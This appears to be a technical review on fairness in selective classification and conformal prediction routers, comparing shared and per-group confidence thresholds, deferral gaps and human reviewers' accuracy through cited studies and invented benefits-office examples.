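*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* first showed that abstaining more often can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Its results for confidence cutoffs apply directly to a router with two labels. Papers on such cutoffs often use "coverage" to mean the share of cases the model answers, which differs from the coverage of prediction sets.

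The researchers used five datasets to train models that classified hair colour in celebrity photos, toxicity in online comments, birds as waterbirds or landbirds, fluid around the lungs in X-rays, and the logical relation between paired sentences in MultiNLI. Each group combined a true label with an attribute that could mislead the model. For example, most blond people in the celebrity photos were women, and blond men appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos.

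Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the results for the group that had the lowest accuracy to begin with varied:

- On hair colour, accuracy fell.
- On birds, X-rays and comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, with little overall gain.
- On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of the cases, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

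A case's *margin* is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong, so a confident mistake has a large negative margin. With a confidence cutoff of 1, the model abstains on every case with a margin between −1 and 1. Its accuracy on the rest is the share of cases with margins above 1, divided by the share with margins above 1 or below −1. The table applies this calculation to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

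| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Share of cases kept | Accuracy on the cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 33% | 65% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 33% | 35% |

Abstention improves accuracy in the first two groups, but the gap between them grows from 26 to 31 points. In the third group, accuracy falls. The paper proves that for bell curves and a wider family of symmetric distributions, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or higher and lowers it otherwise. The proof doesn't cover lopsided distributions. On the bird photos and X-rays, the worst-off group started above 50%, but its margins had a long tail of confident mistakes, and its accuracy rose at first and then fell.

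A model answering a yes/no question is rarely wrong about more than half of a broad demographic group such as women or older people. It can more easily be wrong about more than half of a group defined by both a demographic trait and the true label, such as blond men or eligible older claimants. An auditor should therefore check the automated error rate separately for eligible and ineligible people within each demographic group.

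The models also did worse for the worst-off group than a hypothetical rule that keeps the same number of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, without regard to group. For the models to match this rule, a group with three times the error rate of everyone else would need at least three times the density of cases where the model is completely unsure. Otherwise, the model makes too many confident mistakes on that group, and a cutoff doesn't remove them.

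The remedy they tested is *group distributionally robust optimization*, which trains a model to minimize the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. This made accuracy before abstention much more similar across groups. Abstaining then improved accuracy for the worst-off group about as fast as under the random rule, though small gaps remained on birds and X-rays. This training requires group labels in the training data and access to the model's weights, so an office that only rents a language model over the internet can't use it.

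### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three models that classify photos by matching them to text descriptions, using the same bird photos and no further training. The results fit the 50% rule with both simple and detailed descriptions. With simple descriptions ("waterbird" or "landbird"), when OpenAI's CLIP answered 69% of cases instead of 89%, its overall error rate fell from 28% to 25%, but the error rate in the worst-off group rose from 57% to 61%. The other two models showed the same pattern. When the descriptions named individual species, error rates in the worst-off group started below 50% and fell as the models abstained more.

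The choice of confidence score also affects how unequally a shared threshold treats groups. Sahoo and colleagues compared two scores, the top label's raw score and its margin over the second label's raw score. With species names and a target of answering 80% of cases, the margin left one group's answered share 13 to 22 points below the overall share. The top-label score reduced this shortfall to 4 to 6 points, while overall error rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, NICO++, switching from the margin to the top-label score had a smaller effect on the shortfall and raised the error rate in the worst-off group by 5 to 7 points.

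Adding random noise can make any score fairer in this sense, since a model using a purely random score would answer equally often for every group. Sahoo and colleagues therefore checked whether the top-label score did better than noise, and found that it didn't for CLIP on NICO++. Their groups are photo backgrounds and settings, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to groups of people.

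In a test on income prediction, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that a model that abstained when uncertain still had false negative rates that differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. When the model also rejected predictions at high risk of being unfair, the largest difference between groups fell to 20 points.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that if all groups have the same error limit, a group with a structurally high error rate will always get fewer answers. "Always" seems too strong, because the number of answers also depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, reports such a case for a model that chooses among fixed options. It was right on 79% of Swiss court rulings and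 73% of grammar questions in Nordic languages. But with errors limited to 5%, it could automate only 1.5% of the rulings, compared with 8% of the grammar questions. These are different tasks, but the same could happen with two demographic groups.

### Three causes that need different remedies

A group's scores can be high because its cases are harder, because the model had too little training data for it, or because the model's confidence is miscalibrated for it. All three can produce the same deferral gap, so an office can't determine what to fix from the gap alone.

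**Harder cases.** In the benefits example, the model's probabilities are accurate for both age groups, but older people submit fewer clear claims. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) use *noise* to mean the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. They prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalize their expected error rates without more information, unless it makes worse predictions than necessary for some people. The remedy is to collect better information, such as a missing employment record. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that extra variables can sometimes reduce uncertainty that looks irreducible. A human reviewer is likely to help most with these cases if they can obtain information that the model doesn't have.

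Deferral rates sometimes vary more by age than by gender, possibly because some age groups have harder cases. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict students' answers and abstain on about 20% of cases. Abstention rates were 19–22% for female, male and unspecified-gender students, but they differed more by age, at 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the age difference to underlying difficulty rather than unfairness.

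If a group has few training examples, the model's predictions for it depend heavily on which examples were included. Chen and colleagues call this *variance* and suggest using a learning curve to estimate how much more data would help. To draw one, an office trains the model on increasingly large samples and plots each group's error rate. If one group's error is still falling, more examples from that group should help. If it has levelled off above the other group's, the cause may be noise, or the model may be too simple to fit both groups. If the model is too simple, a more flexible one could help.

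Abstaining whenever confidence is low can penalize small groups for their size. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from the broader groups that contain a small subgroup, and abstaining only when the data rule out every consistent prediction.

A model's confidence can be reliable for a group even when its training data probably contain few examples of that group, so an office should measure calibration directly. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options. The researchers expected Jev's confidence to be less reliable on Indian English dialect than on comparable tasks, but it was more reliable. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 6 percentage points on the dialect task, compared with a median of 16 on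 the others. The test covered only one dialect and 266 texts.

**Miscalibrated confidence.** Suppose the benefits model assigns 65% probability to its best guess on claims where it is right 85% of the time. A threshold of 0.70 sends these claims to a human reviewer, although the model could handle many of them. If the model instead assigns 85% on claims where it is right only 65% of the time, the office automates them and gets about a third wrong.

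Gao and colleagues isolated this cause in the Bias in Bios dataset by flattening the model's probabilities for women's biographies only. This didn't change the model's best guesses, but the typical distance from 90% coverage grew from 0.15 to 0.88 percentage points. With two other nonconformity scores, the distance shrank slightly at first, probably because a small distortion offset an existing difference, and then grew to about 1 point.

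There is weaker evidence that language models' stated confidence can vary with demographic cues. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models to answer questions while playing people of different races, genders and ages. Some models' confidence changed with the role, while their answers hardly did. The experiment used older models, and playing a person differs from judging that person's case.

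A shared threshold can treat groups unequally even when the model is well calibrated overall. The average calibration error of Imam's largest model was 1.6 percentage points across all test questions, but up to 9.1 points within individual datasets. The model was overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others, so the errors partly cancelled out in the overall figure. A single correction for everybody can't fix both. Calibration differed by task, and language had no detectable effect on matched questions.

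Rescaling a model's confidence scores may not change which cases it keeps. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that standard rescaling rarely changes the order in which a model ranks cases by confidence. If the order and the overall deferral rate stay the same, each group's deferral rate does too. To narrow the gap between groups' deferral rates, a correction has to move one group's cases relative to another's in the ranking, for example by rescaling each group separately.

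These causes can occur together. Sargeant and colleagues describe loan applicants whose credit histories are incomplete because of past discrimination and for whom the model's confidence is also miscalibrated. Comparing confidence with accuracy within each group is a sensible first step, because it requires labelled cases but no retraining. Any deferral gap that remains after correcting the confidence suggests harder cases or a lack of training data, which usually take more work to address.

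## What happens when each group gets its own threshold

*Group-wise calibration* (also known as Mondrian calibration) addresses unequal coverage by giving each group its own threshold. This brings every group close to the coverage target, but it usually widens the deferral gap.

Giving each group its own threshold changes only one step of split conformal prediction and leaves the model and the scores the same. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the method as running conformal prediction separately for each group. The office computes a threshold from each group's calibration cases, then applies the threshold for the claimant's group to each new claim.

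Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) prove in *With Malice Towards None* that when each group gets its own threshold, the usual coverage guarantee holds within each group, with n counting only that group's calibration cases. With α = 0.1 and 49 calibration cases, a group's coverage, averaged over possible calibration sets, is therefore between 90% and 92% if no scores are tied. With any one set of 49 cases, the group's actual coverage can easily be 4 points higher or lower.

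### The case for equal coverage

Many fairness criteria conflict with each other, and some researchers argue that enforcing them can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Romano and colleagues therefore want to separate the estimate of risk from the decision about what to do with it, and to make the estimate equally reliable for every group. They would give a decision maker a range of plausible values that contains the true value equally often in every group. The width of the range would show how uncertain the prediction is.

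One case study uses 15,656 people from a 2016 US survey of medical spending. A neural network predicts how much each person uses medical services, on a logarithmic scale. With a shared threshold, everyone got a range of the same width, 2.91, which contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate thresholds brought both groups to about 90%, with average widths of 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people. The predictions were less precise for white people, which the equal widths under the shared threshold did not show.

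Separate thresholds don't require separate models. In the same study, one model trained on everybody gave slightly narrower ranges than a separate model for each group. Separate thresholds may be unnecessary if the score is good enough. With a method that adapts the width of the range to each person, a shared threshold gave 90.5% and 89.4% coverage for the two groups.

One objection is that wider ranges for one group are unfair in themselves. Romano and colleagues reply that if the model's predictions are less certain for a group, decision makers should see that uncertainty, because it may prompt them to collect more data or find better variables. They regard ranges with equal coverage and equal width as a mark of fair treatment.

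This reply is more convincing when the prediction set helps a person decide a case than when it determines whether a person or the model handles it. The benefits office could learn from its router's logs that the model is less certain about older claimants, but those claimants would face delays in the meantime.

Group-wise calibration also requires the office to know each person's group and use it in the decision, which anti-discrimination law sometimes forbids. Romano and colleagues argue that ignoring a protected attribute doesn't prevent discrimination, citing gender-neutral risk scores that overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Where the law restricts use of the attribute, as in US credit decisions, Tasar recommends keeping a shared threshold.

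### The benefits office with two thresholds

The table shows a new invented mix of claims for the benefits office, per 1,000 in each age group.

| Probability of the best guess | Under 40: claims | Under 40: wrong guesses | 40 and over: claims | 40 and over: wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 750 | 40 | 600 | 100 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 100 | 25 | 140 | 35 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 100 | 35 | 130 | 45 |
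| 0.50–0.60 | 50 | 22 | 130 | 58 |

With the shared threshold of 0.70, coverage is 93.5% for the younger group and 86.5% for the older one, as in the earlier example. To reach 90% in each group, the office needs a threshold of 0.60 for the younger group and 0.80 for the older one.

| | Under 40, shared (0.70) | Under 40, own (0.60) | 40 and over, shared (0.70) | 40 and over, own (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
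| Probabilities of eligibility that go to a caseworker | 0.30–0.70 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.20–0.80 |
| Coverage | 93.5% | 90% | 86.5% | 90% |
| Deferral rate | 15% | 5% | 26% | 40% |
| Automated error rate | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.2% | 16.7% |

Giving each group its own threshold closes the 7-point coverage gap but widens the deferral gap from 11 points to 35. A claimant with a 65% chance of eligibility would get an automated decision if they are 39 and a caseworker's decision if they are 40.

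Whether older claimants benefit depends on how accurate the caseworkers are. Suppose they decide 80% of deferred claims correctly in both groups. The older group's final accuracy then rises from 81.3% to 82.0%, because 140 claims move to caseworkers from the model, which decides 75% of them correctly. The younger group's final accuracy falls from 90.5% to 89.0%, because 100 claims move from caseworkers to the model, which decides 65% of them correctly. The accuracy gap narrows, but mainly because younger claimants do worse. Overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points, and the office has to review 40 more of every 2,000 claims.

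### Six datasets

Tasar compared shared and separate thresholds on six datasets that fairness researchers often use. The models predicted income (ACS Income and Adult), reoffending (COMPAS), credit risk (German Credit and Taiwan Credit) or whether a bank customer would sign up for a product (Bank Marketing). The groups differed by sex, race or age. Tasar trained five types of model, repeated everything with 100 random seeds and aimed for 90% coverage. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

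| Dataset | Coverage gap, shared | Coverage gap, separate | Deferral gap, shared | Deferral gap, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Adult | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| Bank Marketing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| German Credit | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 24.7 |
| Taiwan Credit | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Separate thresholds widened the deferral gap on all six datasets, by 2 to 19 points. On German Credit, the router deferred 39.1% of one sex and 14.4% of the other. On Bank Marketing, the shared threshold produced no deferral gap, probably because the models were right about 90% of the time and almost no prediction sets contained both labels. Separate thresholds created a small gap there.

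The results for coverage are weaker than Tasar's summary suggests. According to the summary, separate thresholds reduced the coverage gap by 26% on average and increased the deferral gap by 143%. Averaging the six rows equally gives a 6% reduction (from 2.4 to 2.2 points) and a 172% increase (from 4.0 to 10.8 points). Tasar's averages may give some datasets more weight, but the main text doesn't explain the difference. Another table in the paper gives average deferral gaps of 4.9 and 11.6 points, and a third gives 5.0 and 9.0 points. The individual rows are safer to rely on than any of these averages.

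The coverage gap grew with separate thresholds on COMPAS, German Credit and Taiwan Credit. Tasar attributes this to small calibration sets, and a rough calculation supports that. German Credit left about 100 cases for setting thresholds and 200 for testing. If 30% of them came from one group and 70% from the other, chance alone would produce an average coverage gap of about 4 points with a shared threshold and about 6 points with separate thresholds, because each separate threshold adds its own random error. Tasar reports 3.5 and 5.7. For the other two datasets, with groups split 60:40, the same calculation gives increases of about 1.1 points on COMPAS and 0.5 on Taiwan Credit. Tasar reports increases of 1.5 and 0.2.

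Separate thresholds clearly helped coverage on Adult, where the shared threshold had left a real gap of 5 points. On datasets where coverage was already nearly equal, they mostly added noise and still widened the deferral gap. An office should check that its coverage gap is larger than chance would produce before setting separate thresholds.

One of Tasar's own comparisons casts some doubt on the claim that the trade-off is fundamental. Weighting the scores by the model's confidence gave an average coverage gap of 1.9 points and a deferral gap of 4.8 points. Both are lower than the shared threshold's averages (3.2 and 5.2), and the coverage gap is also lower than the 2.3 points for separate thresholds. A better score may therefore narrow both gaps at once, at least when neither is already as small as it can be.

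### The cardiovascular audit

Tasar compares two groups at a time. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* calibrated separately for six groups, defined by sex and three age bands. The data come from 442,067 respondents to a 2022 US telephone survey, and the models estimate whether each person has ever had a heart attack. The figures below are for a model whose reasoning people can inspect directly. The automated error rates are calculated from the other rows, using the formula that corrects for empty sets.

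| | Ages 18–39 | Ages 40–59 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, shared threshold | 99.3% | 95.4% | 81.8% |
| Coverage, separate thresholds | 90.1% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Two-label sets, shared | 3.5% | 29.5% | 58.6% |
| Two-label sets, separate | 0% | 9.2% | 71.2% |
| Empty sets, shared | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty sets, separate | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated error rate, shared | 0.8% | 6.6% | 44% |
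| Automated error rate, separate | 0.5% | 11.4% | 34% |

Separate thresholds fixed coverage for the oldest adults, but about a third of their automated results would still be wrong, because all the misses fall in the 29% of cases the model handles alone. A clinic that wanted a low error rate among automated results would have to set a target for that rate directly.

Separate thresholds had the opposite effect on people aged 40 to 59. The router deferred far fewer of them, and their automated error rate rose from 6.6% to 11.4%. The gap in deferral rates between men and women also grew, from 1.6 percentage points under the shared threshold to 13.6 under separate ones.

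Equal coverage across one attribute does not guarantee equal coverage across another. When the researchers used separate thresholds for men and women only, coverage was 90% for both sexes but still 82% for adults aged 60 and over.

The high deferral rates partly reflect how the researchers trained the model. Only 5.7% of respondents reported a heart attack, so a model that always answered "no" would be right for 94% of them and could meet a 90% target without any two-label sets, but it would find no heart attacks. To avoid this, the researchers gave the rare positive cases extra weight in training, which made the predicted risks much too high. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 23 to 29 percentage points across the models trained this way. These inflated risks probably produced many of the two-label sets. The researchers show that recalibrating the model or training it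 without the weights corrects the probabilities, but they don't report how often such a model would defer. The unequal coverage doesn't seem to depend on the weights, because a model trained without them had almost the same coverage as the weighted one in each age band.

#### A hybrid policy

The empty sets among the youngest adults are a side effect of lowering their coverage from 99.3% to the target. If the clinic refers people with empty sets, it refers more of the youngest adults than before. Otherwise, it has to act on the model's best guess without a prediction set to support it.

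The audit's hybrid policy therefore keeps the shared threshold for ages 18 to 39 and uses separate thresholds for everyone else. The youngest adults then have 99.3% coverage, 3.5% deferral and no empty sets, while the other age bands keep their results from separate thresholds. Coverage is no longer equal across age bands, but none is more than slightly below 90%. This is enough if the main goal is to protect each group from too little coverage.

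The researchers report that the hybrid beat both other policies under every weighting of costs they examined, but that can't hold for all possible weightings. A clinic that cared most about mistakes among people aged 40 to 59 would prefer the shared threshold, under which 4.6% of that group's prediction sets missed the true label instead of 10.3%. The clinic could also extend the hybrid by giving each group the higher of the shared threshold and its own. No group's coverage would then fall, but the clinic would have to review 29.5% of that age band instead of 9.2%.

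### Why equal coverage and equal set size conflict

Gao and colleagues prove that the conflict isn't specific to particular datasets. Their results concern average set size, which equals 1 plus the deferral rate when there are two labels and no empty sets. The results assume unlimited calibration data, so sampling error doesn't cause the conflict.

Their Theorem 3 shows what happens when coverage is equal. Suppose that group B needs a higher threshold than group A to reach 90% coverage, and that B already has larger sets when both groups use A's threshold. Raising B's threshold can only add labels to its sets, so:

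B's average size at its own threshold ≥ B's average size at A's threshold > A's average size at its own threshold

In the benefits office, the younger group's threshold is 0.60. At that threshold, the average set size is 1.05 for younger claimants and 1.13 for older ones. Raising the older group's threshold to 0.80 increases its average to 1.40. The theorem also assumes that scores have a continuous distribution. With more than two groups, the condition on set sizes has to hold only for the two groups with the highest thresholds.

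Theorem 4 covers the reverse policy, in which the office chooses thresholds that give every group the same average set size. Let λ be the common size, and let λ(A) and λ(B) be the sizes that the groups would have at 90% coverage, with λ(A) < λ < λ(B). Then:

coverage of A − coverage of B ≥ κ(A) × (λ − λ(A)) + κ(B) × (λ(B) − λ)

Here κ is a lower limit on how much a group's coverage changes for each label added to or removed from its average set. To calculate it, Gao and colleagues divide the slowest rate at which coverage rises with the threshold by the fastest rate at which set size rises. They assume that, between the two thresholds, both rates stay within fixed limits and coverage keeps rising.

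Suppose the office wants to defer 20% of each age group, for an average set size of 1.20, and κ is 0.2 for both groups. The coverage gap must then be at least 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 7 points. If claims are evenly distributed within each row of the table, the actual gap would be about 10 points. The office would need thresholds of about 0.75 for younger claimants and 0.65 for older ones, which would give coverage of about 95% and 84%. Coverage would therefore be more unequal than it is with the shared threshold.

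#### Exceptions

The two goals are compatible if the group that needs the higher threshold starts with *smaller* sets. Suppose the shared threshold of 0.70 defers 30% of younger claims but 6% of older ones, because the model makes confident mistakes about older claimants. The same threshold changes as before lower deferral by 10 percentage points for younger claimants and raise it by 14 points for older ones. Both groups end up with 90% coverage and 20% deferral.

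The conflict also concerns equal coverage, but an office may only need each group's coverage to meet the target. It could defer the same 40% of claims in each group, which would give older claimants 90% coverage and younger ones more than 96%, so both groups would meet the target. Caseworkers would then review 800 of every 2,000 claims instead of 450.

With three or more labels, average set size no longer determines the deferral rate, so a router might defer cases from two groups equally often even though the groups' average set sizes differ.

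#### How large the conflict is in practice

Gao and colleagues measured both directions of the conflict on the three datasets from their study of shared thresholds. The set-size gaps below come from their results for individual groups. The last two columns give the typical (root mean square) change in a group's coverage, measured from 90% for the shared threshold and from the group's coverage at its own threshold for equal set sizes.

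| Dataset | Set-size gap, shared threshold | Set-size gap, separate thresholds | Coverage change, shared threshold | Coverage change, equal set sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 0.001 labels | 0.009 labels | 0.15 points | 0.17 points |
| MultiNLI | 0.10 labels | 0.26 labels | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| FACET | 0.41 labels | 0.83 labels | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |

The conflict between equal coverage and equal set sizes hardly matters for men and women in Bias in Bios. On MultiNLI and FACET, separate thresholds at least doubled the set-size gap. Equalizing set sizes disturbed coverage more than the shared threshold did on all three datasets, though only by a tiny amount on Bias in Bios.

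Separate calibration can also backfire for a small group, as the FACET results for older people show. With the shared threshold, their coverage was slightly too low, at 89.0%. But calibrating on only their own cases, roughly 540, lowered the threshold and reduced their average set from 2.33 to 1.99 labels. The reported figures imply that their coverage on the test data then fell to 86.3% or less. The drop may be due to chance, because the test data include few older people. Even so, an office with the same data would have lowered coverage on the test cases for the group it was trying to help.

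### Do different base rates cause the conflict?

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have a given outcome, such as the share of claimants who are eligible. Tasar argues that equal coverage and equal deferral can't both hold when base rates differ. The argument follows well-known results showing that risk scores generally can't be equally reliable for two groups and also produce equal error rates when base rates differ. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the conflict to differences in the thresholds that groups need, whatever causes those differences.

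Their explanation is more accurate. Suppose that 30% of younger claimants and 70% of older claimants are eligible, and that the model's probabilities of eligibility for the two groups are mirror images. For every ineligible younger claimant with a probability of 0.10, there is an eligible older claimant with a probability of 0.90. In both cases, the true label has a score of 0.10. The two groups have the same distribution of scores, so they need the same threshold, and the router defers them equally often despite their different base rates.

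Equal base rates don't prevent the conflict either. If half of each age group in the benefits example were eligible, the thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80 could still defer 5% of younger claimants and 40% of older ones, because the model's predictions are less certain for older claimants.

Tasar's proof also assumes, among other conditions, that the model's probabilities are distributed similarly in both groups, so the mirror-image example doesn't contradict it. The example does show that a difference in base rates isn't enough to produce the conflict. Tasar's description of the mechanism also mentions groups with "lower base rates or harder classification", and harder classification can produce the conflict without lower base rates.

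Tasar's results show no clear link between how much the groups' base rates differ and how much separate thresholds widen the deferral gap. On ACS Income, base rates differ by 14.5 points, the second-largest difference of the six datasets, but the deferral gap grew by only 2 points, the smallest increase. On German Credit, base rates differ by 10.2 points and the gap grew by 18.6 points. The correlation across the six datasets is only about 0.2, though six datasets are too few to rule out a link.

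For a router with two groups and two labels, an auditor can use the results under the shared threshold to predict how separate thresholds will change the deferral gap, without looking at base rates. The group with coverage below the target will get a higher threshold, and the group with coverage above it will get a lower one. If the group with too little coverage already has the higher deferral rate, separate thresholds will widen the gap. If it has the lower deferral rate, they will narrow the gap or reverse it.

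## What human reviewers do with prediction sets and deferred cases

Setting a separate threshold for each group brings coverage close to equal across groups, but in randomized trials by Cresswell and colleagues it made the benefit of prediction sets less equal. The 600 participants saw the sets as an aid and decided every case themselves. Less is known about people who see only deferred cases, because many studies of deferral simulate the reviewers.

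### Three tasks and four conditions

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each worked on one of three tasks:

- In FACET, they saw a photo for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The groups were the ages that the people in the photos appeared to be.
- In Bias in Bios, they read a biography of a woman or a man and chose from 10 occupations.
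- In RAVDESS, they heard a female or male actor speak a short phrase and chose from eight emotions.

Each task had four conditions, with 50 people randomly assigned to each. People in one condition had no help. The others saw prediction sets made with a shared threshold, with a separate threshold for each demographic group, or with a method called *average-k*. Average-k includes every label whose probability is above a single cutoff, chosen so that the sets contain k labels on average. The researchers adjusted k until coverage reached about 90%, which was also the target for the other two methods.

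Each participant did 20 practice trials and 50 scored ones, with a small bonus for each right answer. They could choose any label, including one outside the set, and saw the right answer after each trial. The researchers had preregistered the hypotheses that prediction sets would help some groups more than others and that separate thresholds would make this inequality worse.

They estimated the effects with generalized estimating equations, a type of regression:

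log odds of a right answer ~ condition × group + difficulty

The multiplication sign means each condition can have a different effect on each group. Difficulty is the size of the case's prediction set under the shared threshold. The table gives the odds ratios compared with no help, and an asterisk marks those that differ from 1 at the 5% significance level.

| Group | Average-k | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
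|---|---|---|---|
| Photos: younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| Photos: middle | 1.12 | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Photos: older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photos: age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.91* | 1.46* | 1.91* |
| Biographies: men | 1.42* | 1.63* | 1.44* |
| Voices: women | 1.32* | 1.34* | 1.43* |
| Voices: men | 1.30* | 1.36* | 1.12 |

Separate thresholds produced a higher maxROR than the shared threshold in all three tasks. They also made set sizes much less equal.

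| Task | Prediction sets | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | maxROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Photos | shared | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photos | separate | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Biographies | shared | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | separate | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
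| Voices | average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
| Voices | shared | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voices | separate | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

The 11.4-point coverage gap for photos is much larger than the 2.8 points that Gao and colleagues measured on FACET. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photos show older people, so a few photos can change that group's coverage by several points.

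### Why equal coverage might help the easier group

Setting a separate threshold for each group tends to enlarge the prediction sets of groups that are harder for the model and shrink those of easier groups. Cresswell and colleagues connect this to an earlier study, which found that people's accuracy depended more on set size than on coverage, and that people did best when the set contained only one label. Equalizing coverage therefore makes the sets more useful for the easier group and less useful for the harder one.

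Higher coverage can lower accuracy if it requires larger sets. In an invented extreme case, a person knows nothing about the task and picks a label at random from the set. With a shared threshold, the harder group has 86% coverage and three labels in every set, so the person is right 29% of the time. With its own threshold, the group has 90% coverage but four labels in every set, and accuracy falls to 22.5%. The easier group starts with 94% coverage and two labels in every set, for an accuracy of 47%. If its own threshold lowers coverage to 90% but reduces half of the sets to one label, accuracy rises to 67.5%. Most people can rule out some labels themselves, so the real effect should be smaller.

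In the trials, unequal benefit across groups correlated strongly with differences in set size and in how often a set contained only one label, so Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing one of these. Unequal benefit did not correlate with coverage gaps or with differences in how often people chose a label from the set.

### How strong is the evidence?

The case against equal coverage is fairly good, but the case for set size as the explanation is weaker.

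Chance inflates maxROR in small samples, as it does other gaps. Each condition produced about 2,500 answers per task, but only about 160 of those in the photo task concerned older people. Their odds ratio of 0.91 could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation, treating answers as independent and assuming 70% accuracy, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.5. By the same calculation, sets that helped every group equally would still produce a maxROR of around 1.4 for photos and 1.1 for the other two tasks. The rise from 1.26 to 1.51 for photos is therefore weak evidence by itself.

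Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that the group effects are often not significant, and they rely on the pattern recurring across tasks. If separate thresholds made no difference, maxROR would still rise in all three tasks by chance about one time in eight.

Comparing the two kinds of threshold gives stronger evidence. For biographies, moving from the shared threshold to separate ones multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.31 for women and 0.88 for men. MaxROR understates this change because the shared threshold had helped more with men's biographies, whereas separate thresholds helped more with women's. For voices, the multipliers were 1.07 for women and 0.82 for men. The difference between women and men is roughly three standard errors from zero for biographies and two for voices, so chance is unlikely to explain either.

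The average-k results don't fit the set-size explanation well. For biographies, average-k sets had almost no set-size gap, but their maxROR was as high as that of separate thresholds. For photos, they had a larger set-size gap than the shared threshold but a lower maxROR. The reported correlation is based on nine combinations of task and method. For each, the researchers compared only the groups that benefited most and least, which may hide set-size differences involving other groups. No condition was designed to equalize set sizes, so the trials didn't directly test the recommendation to do so.

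Average-k is also the condition closest to the benefits office. When the score is one minus the probability, a shared threshold includes every label whose probability is high enough, which is the average-k rule. The shared-threshold sets in the trials used more complicated scores that also depend on each label's rank. Compared with average-k, separate thresholds raised maxROR for photos (from 1.11 to 1.51) and voices (from 1.02 to 1.28), but not for biographies (from 1.34 to 1.33).

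The researchers also tuned the scores separately for the two kinds of threshold. For voices, the penalty for including labels ranked below third was 10.49 with the shared threshold, which practically rules out sets of more than three labels. With separate thresholds, it was 0.43. Some of the increase in the set-size gap may come from this weaker penalty.

The trials also differ from office work. More than half of the participants were in their twenties, and only 10 of the 600 were 60 or over. Caseworkers have more experience and, unlike the participants, rarely learn the right answer a few seconds after each decision. Participants were also told the expected coverage, which was misleading for some age groups when coverage differed by 11 points.

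### What the trials imply for a router

The trials tested prediction sets as an aid to people, and the sets seem to help most when they contain a single label. A router would automate those cases, so the improvements may not carry over to reviewers who see only the remaining ones.

The results are most relevant to a router that shows reviewers the prediction set for each deferred case. With only two labels, as in the benefits office, the set for a deferred case always contains both, so the caseworker learns only that the model was unsure. With ten or twenty labels, the set can narrow down the options, possibly more for one group than for another.

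The published trial data could be used to estimate how accurately reviewers decide deferred cases in each group, which the paper doesn't do. Participants who had no help saw the same pool of cases, and the researchers know each case's prediction set under the shared threshold. The estimate would be these participants' accuracy, by group, on cases whose sets contain more than one label. Later experiments use language models in place of participants, which makes it cheaper to compare calibration methods.

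Sending uncertain cases to experts can improve overall accuracy. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* tested a system that does this at different error rates α. With a very low α, the system deferred almost everything and was about as accurate as its best expert. With a high α and no empty sets, it was about as accurate as the model. For a range of values in between, it was more accurate than either. A system could achieve these overall results while becoming more accurate for one group and less accurate for another.

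### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Pesenti and colleagues tested how the mix of deferred cases affects reviewers by having participants classify 150 images of galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth", without telling them whether their answers were right. All images came from the same two pools, and only the mix differed. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the overall averages.

| Smooth galaxies in the mix | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy |
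|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

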